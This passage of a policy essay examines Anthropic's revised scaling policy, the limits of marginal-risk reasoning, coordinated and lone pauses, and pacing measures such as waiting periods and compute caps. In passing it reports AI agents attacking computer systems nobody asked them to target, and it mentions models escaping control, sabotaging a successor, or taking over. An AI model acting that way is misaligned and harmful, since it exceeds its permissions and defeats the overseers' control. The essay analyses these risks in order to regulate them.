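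The third premise is the hardest to judge. Amodei argues that competition can improve safety. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. This works best for the leading company. But Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field", so a leader that paused would lose influence but also slow the race. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Anthropic acknowledges in version 3.4 that the situation in which pausing alone would do harm "has not yet arisen".

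Williams and Freund consider the competition problem real, and they came to view the revision more positively after first reacting negatively. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept its promise, paused when necessary, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that each model added little risk even when that was false. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could be extremely expensive.

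They still see drawbacks in Anthropic's decision not to pause. A pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and it might have moved governments to act. A report concluding that the risk is unacceptable won't have the same effect if the company carries on regardless. And if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been lobbying harder for it. In November Amodei partly answered this criticism by outlining a law that would include limits on the speed of AI research done by AI.

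Honesty about a broken rule is better than pretending to keep it, but it doesn't make the next model any safer.

### Absolute and marginal risk

The step from the fourth premise to the fifth should be questioned more than it usually is. Suppose five companies have similar models that could help terrorists make a weapon. To use invented numbers, the chance of a catastrophe is 5 percent once any one model is available, and each additional model adds only 0.05 percentage points, since terrorists who already have one gain little from another. Each company can correctly say that if the other four models are released, releasing its own adds a risk of only 1 in 2,000. All five would pass a limit of 1 in 1,000 on added risk, but the total risk to society would be 5.2 percent.

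Version 3.4 defines marginal risk analysis in terms of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". In the example the risk is avoidable, because each company continues only because it assumes the others will. The blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports a similar worry among people who follow the industry, who ask why anyone else should make the commitment if a company founded on safety can't.

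Marginal reasoning is also much weaker for loss of control than for misuse. Suppose each of the five companies' models has an independent 1 percent chance of escaping and causing a catastrophe. Four such models carry a total risk of about 3.9 percent, and a fifth raises it to 4.9 percent. The fifth company adds almost as much risk as it would if it were the only developer, so having careless rivals barely excuses it.

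A company can reply that, by publishing safety research and setting an example, it lowers the risk from its rivals' models by more than the risk it adds itself. Amodei makes roughly this claim about Anthropic. The claim might be true, but it is hard to test, and any developer that employs safety researchers could make it.

Anthropic puts some conditions on marginal reasoning. If it finds that AI systems such as its own pose a high absolute risk and goes ahead partly because rivals would anyway, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role, the risk report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. These conditions help by making the reasoning visible,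 but none limits the total risk.

An absolute limit on each company's risk does not fully solve the problem either, because these risks add up and only someone with authority over all the companies can cap the total.

### Pausing together

Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. If it has, or will soon have, a model that meets the AI-research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument and Anthropic has not yet matched their safeguards.

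These promises don't cover the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one company is careless. They would also do little if every company made them. If five companies in a close race each promised to match their competitors' safeguards once every competitor had strong ones, all five could keep the promise forever without slowing down, because none would have to go first.

A better agreement would bind all developers at once. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, that developer pauses and notifies the others, who pause related work too. They all resume once they have analysed the danger and taken adequate precautions. Companies could do this voluntarily, under a contract, or through a shared auditor, or the law could require it. A contract among competitors to hold back products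 might violate antitrust law, which is one reason to involve a government.

Anthropic's public position on a joint pause has varied somewhat. Fortune (2026) described a June post by Anthropic staff members Marina Favaro and Jack Clark as urging an industry-wide pause. In November Amodei called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", chiefly because he thought authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, though he wanted the industry to slow down.

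That objection is stronger against a pause in one country than against a pause that China joins. In Scott Alexander's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter proposes a mutual pause, and an opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead. The supporter would rather discuss the difficulties a mutual pause does face, such as China refusing to sign, or signing and then cheating in secret. The proposed pause covers only training new models, so people could keep using existing ones.

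### A lone pause with an end date

A company that can't get an agreement could still pause first, for a fixed period, and announce that it will resume if its rivals don't follow. This limits how far it can fall behind. Suppose the total risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if nobody pauses and 7 percent if everyone does. If nobody else joined, an open-ended pause would raise the risk to 13 percent, because careless companies would take the lead, but a three-month pause would raise it only to 10.5 percent. The open-ended pause is then worthwhile only if the others are at least 50 percent likely to join, while a chance of about 14 percent is enough for the three-month pause.

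The end date may also make others less likely to join. A rival that knows the pause will last three months can wait, and use the time to catch up. During the debate over the essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, one participant argued that a unilateral halt is not credible without assurances, does little about the wider race, and gives an advantage to the least responsible companies. An end date reduces that advantage but not the other two problems. Inspectors could make the pause more credible by confirming that the company had stopped training. The company could also renew the pause a month at a time while talks were making progress, so that rivals wouldn't know how long they had to wait.

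Such a pause could persuade governments even if it failed to persuade competitors, since a company that gives up three months of progress is plainly not warning about danger just to advertise its product. The company would have to pause while it was among the leading developers, because nobody would notice a pause by a developer in tenth place.

This commitment is still weaker than the graded rule, because if no rival follows, the company can resume after three months with no better evidence about its model than before.

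## Slowing development without relying on a risk estimate

A government that can't tell whether the next model carries a risk of 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 can still limit how fast companies build it. To enforce the limit, auditors only have to measure things like a model's age or the hours that chips spend on research. Supporters call this "pacing", and in 2026 many people at AI companies came to favour it.

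In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. They wanted the option of slowing down but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not specify what the tools would be. Four months later, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained that nobody knew yet what pacing meant, so opponents attacked supporters for policies the supporters didn't want, and supporters promised benefits that might never arrive.

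In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones available then. Two developments convinced him that this had changed. AI had begun to speed up AI research drastically, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He believes an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

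### Waiting periods

A waiting period here is a fixed delay between finishing a model and using it to build its successor. The company may sell the model in the meantime. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days at first and would let a government agency lengthen the period. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested about nine months.

Making a company wait before it uses its newest models for research slows it most when AI is improving quickly. As an illustration, suppose help from AI doubles the speed of research every year. A company limited to three-month-old models then works about 16 percent slower than one using its newest models. If the speed doubles every two months, the restricted company works about 65 percent slower. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself therefore give up little by agreeing to a waiting period.

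A company could try to avoid the waiting period by improving its models in small steps. Amodei's proposal covers only a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so someone has to decide how much better a model must be to trigger a new waiting period. Auditors also have to judge which tasks count as building a successor, since the same model might both test safeguards and design training methods.

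According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, describes the delay as an experiment and a small first step.

### Caps on computing power

A compute cap limits the share of a company's computing power that goes into capability research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a cap of 15 percent. In their illustrative example, a company starts with 64 percent of its computing power in capability research and 19 percent in serving customers. Under the cap, it would move most of the research share to safety work and serving customers, so it would keep earning money from its existing chips.

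Because the cap is a percentage, it allows more research as companies buy more chips. If a company's computing power doubles every six months and it cuts the share used for capability research from 64 to 15 percent, it will be back to its original amount of that research in about 13 months. A regulator who wanted a lasting slowdown would have to keep lowering the percentage.

To verify the cap, companies would log every job that runs on their chips, sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. Each disclosure would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had not counted as capability research. In the longer version on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that this basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would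 have strong reasons to cheat. They might mislabel research or run it on somebody else's chips. With extra checks, Dean and Larsen think auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all computing power, a company that reports using 15 percent of its computing power for capability research could be using 21 percent.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, narrowly prefer caps to waiting periods but would ideally have both. A cap slows research as soon as it takes effect, while a waiting period has more effect later, once AI does most of the research.

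### Delayed training runs

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining (the first phase of training) for its next Claude model from November to January, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. The company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues during it. Both can be right, because the delay may cost Anthropic a good deal commercially and gives its security staff six weeks to prepare before there are new weights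 to steal, even if the field as a whole hardly slows down.

### How much time each measure buys

The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect of each measure. AI research counts as fully automated when AI matches the best human researchers at it.

| Measure | Main assumptions | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | A company keeps it up throughout the period of rapid AI progress | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research, and 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
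| 60- to 90-day waiting period | It starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model | About 2 months to fully automated AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 15 percent compute cap | It starts in January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion |

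The waiting-period and training-delay figures are medians, and Lifland says the estimate for the longer waiting period is highly uncertain. He also thinks the model slightly understates the effect of the training delay. The two-month figure for the longer waiting period is probably too high, since Amodei's version wouldn't cover every small improvement. All four estimates come from one group, which expects AI to automate AI research very soon. If that automation is years away, waiting periods will slow development much less, though they will also be less necessary.

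The cap looks like by far the strongest measure, but Larsen and Dean think even a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that time to negotiate something more durable.

### Moving computing power to safety research

In Gan's model, moving computing power from customers to safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. It is better in the model to do more of the safety work early, because the knowledge gained reduces every later danger. The gains from adding computing power diminish quickly, partly because Gan assumes that half of a lab's safety learning needs no dedicated computing power. Doubling safety research's share of computing power from 5 to 10 percent speeds up this learning by only about a fifth.

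Gan also asks whether the extra computing power should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives, but it delays better services for customers. A lab that halves the share of its computing power used for research finishes an 18-month period of rapid progress only about four months late, because research speed depends on the square root of computing power and the lab keeps adding chips. Gan asks customers to give up the equivalent of about two months of services. Cutting research as well would lower the risk by less than one further percentage point.

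That result depends on how the lab initially divides its computing power. Gan assumes that capability research gets 50 percent. If research gets more than about 64 percent, customers lose less for each reduction in risk when the cuts come from research. In one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of spending on computing power was for uses other than serving paying customers, so a lab like that should probably cut research.

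Gan takes the starting risk of 75 percent from the AI Futures Project. Gan then sets the productivity of safety research by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would lower that risk to 40 percent, which is also the group's figure. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses the same two figures, so it isn't an independent check on Gan's analysis.

Gan also tries a starting risk of 25 percent, which the same kind of shift lowers to 14 percent. In both cases, the shift removes roughly half of the hazard, which is the monthly danger added up over the whole period. A regulator could therefore recommend the shift without knowing whether 25 or 75 percent was closer to the truth, which is the main attraction of measures that don't rely on a risk estimate.

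### The case against safety cases for now

The graded rule requires a developer to justify each step before taking it. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises schemes in which outside auditors can halt a company that fails to show a model is safe to deploy. It argues that governments should use speed limits instead until they know how to judge the evidence.

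Westover compares such a scheme to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows where the edge is should brake early, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. A company that stops just short of building a dangerous model has also worked out most of how to build one, and a foreign government might steal that knowledge. Rivals also have more reason to believe a company that slows down now than one that promises to stop later.

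These objections apply mainly to rules about deployment. The graded rule also covers training and internal use, and a regulator could count theft among the ways a catastrophe could happen. The rule could also include a safety margin in case the measures for slowing development work poorly, although nobody knows how large it would need to be.

Westover's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. If regulators applied the graded rule strictly, companies would have to stop. Westover expects regulators to apply it loosely, because the arguments will be confusing and the pressure to continue will be enormous. Companies would then carry on as before, but with official approval. Anthropic's experience supports this worry. It gave up its commitment to pause partly because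 its own thresholds had proved ambiguous.

A 15 percent cap is harder to dispute than a regulator's judgement of safety cases, because auditors can apply the same cap to every company, while a regulator could favour some companies over others. Choosing the cap still requires some view of the danger, but a rough one is enough.

### Why a speed limit isn't enough

A speed limit on AI development never requires a company to stop. A company that obeys a 15 percent cap can still build a model that nobody knows how to control, perhaps a year later than it otherwise would, even if safety researchers haven't solved the problem by then. The cap would also apply the same limit to a company with a well-understood model and a company whose model had just tried to sabotage its successor.

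The AI Futures Project made a similar argument in August, in the proposal that included its monthly risk ceiling. Most of the delay from a constant cap comes while models are still fairly weak, but time would be worth more later, when the danger is greater and more capable models can help with safety research. A good safety-case regime would slow companies down at that point and give them a reason to choose safer designs, such as models whose reasoning people can read, even when those designs cost more. The group considered a risk limit enforced by outside assessors ideal, but thought it would take longer to prepare and be easier to do badly. This is consistent with Westover's post, which argues against relying on safety cases now and recommends that governments develop a science of risk assessment.

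### Combining the two

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes three abilities needed for safe AI development. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a particular development is. Capability restraint is the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, argues that people should at least "build the brakes", so they can stop if they get stronger evidence of danger.

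The graded rule ties restraint to risk evaluation, so it fails when evaluation is poor. A speed limit provides some restraint even then, and the time gained can go into safety research and better evaluation. Governments could start with a cap and a waiting period, and require companies to spend part of the freed computing power on safety research. Meanwhile, evaluators working inside the companies could learn to judge the risks better. Developers would still need strong grounds for believing the risk was low before taking the most dangerous steps, such as letting AI systems run AI research without supervision. A developer without such grounds would have to stop, however slowly it had reached that point. As evaluation improved, regulators could rely more on this requirement and relax the speed limit for developers who had met it.

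The Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggests that regulators decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and treat these as thresholds. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources into other work, such as new applications.

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, also combines the two approaches. It outlines a law with five principles:

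- **Risk assessment:** companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing:** government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators:** outside experts get roughly the same access as employees.
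- **A speed limit:** a waiting period keeps AI from building its own successors without human involvement.
- **Pacing the frontier:** the law limits how fast the most advanced models progress.

Amodei wants the federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but doubts the plan's premise that competent, moderately cautious companies can make the risk acceptable. Lifland supports the first three principles and likes the waiting period but wants it to be longer. He prefers compute caps to Amodei's proposal to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. He also thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so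 would require an international agreement.

California legislators may act before Congress. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a state bill, introduced on 8 December, that would impose a compute cap and a waiting period starting in April 2027. The bill doesn't yet specify the cap's percentage or the number of days in the waiting period. It exempts models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, and Lifland and colleagues warn that a new model below that threshold may already be better at research than the older, larger models the waiting period would allow. The bill doesn't require independent checks of companies' reported computing use until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins.

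An international version would be even harder. Carlsmith points out that chips are much easier to monitor than new algorithms, and that better algorithms make any uncontrolled chips more dangerous. He separates "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. Governments might have to show one another their most valuable algorithms to green-light a model together. They could agree on a halt first and leave approvals for later, but if the halt started to fail, they might have very little time to work out an approval process.
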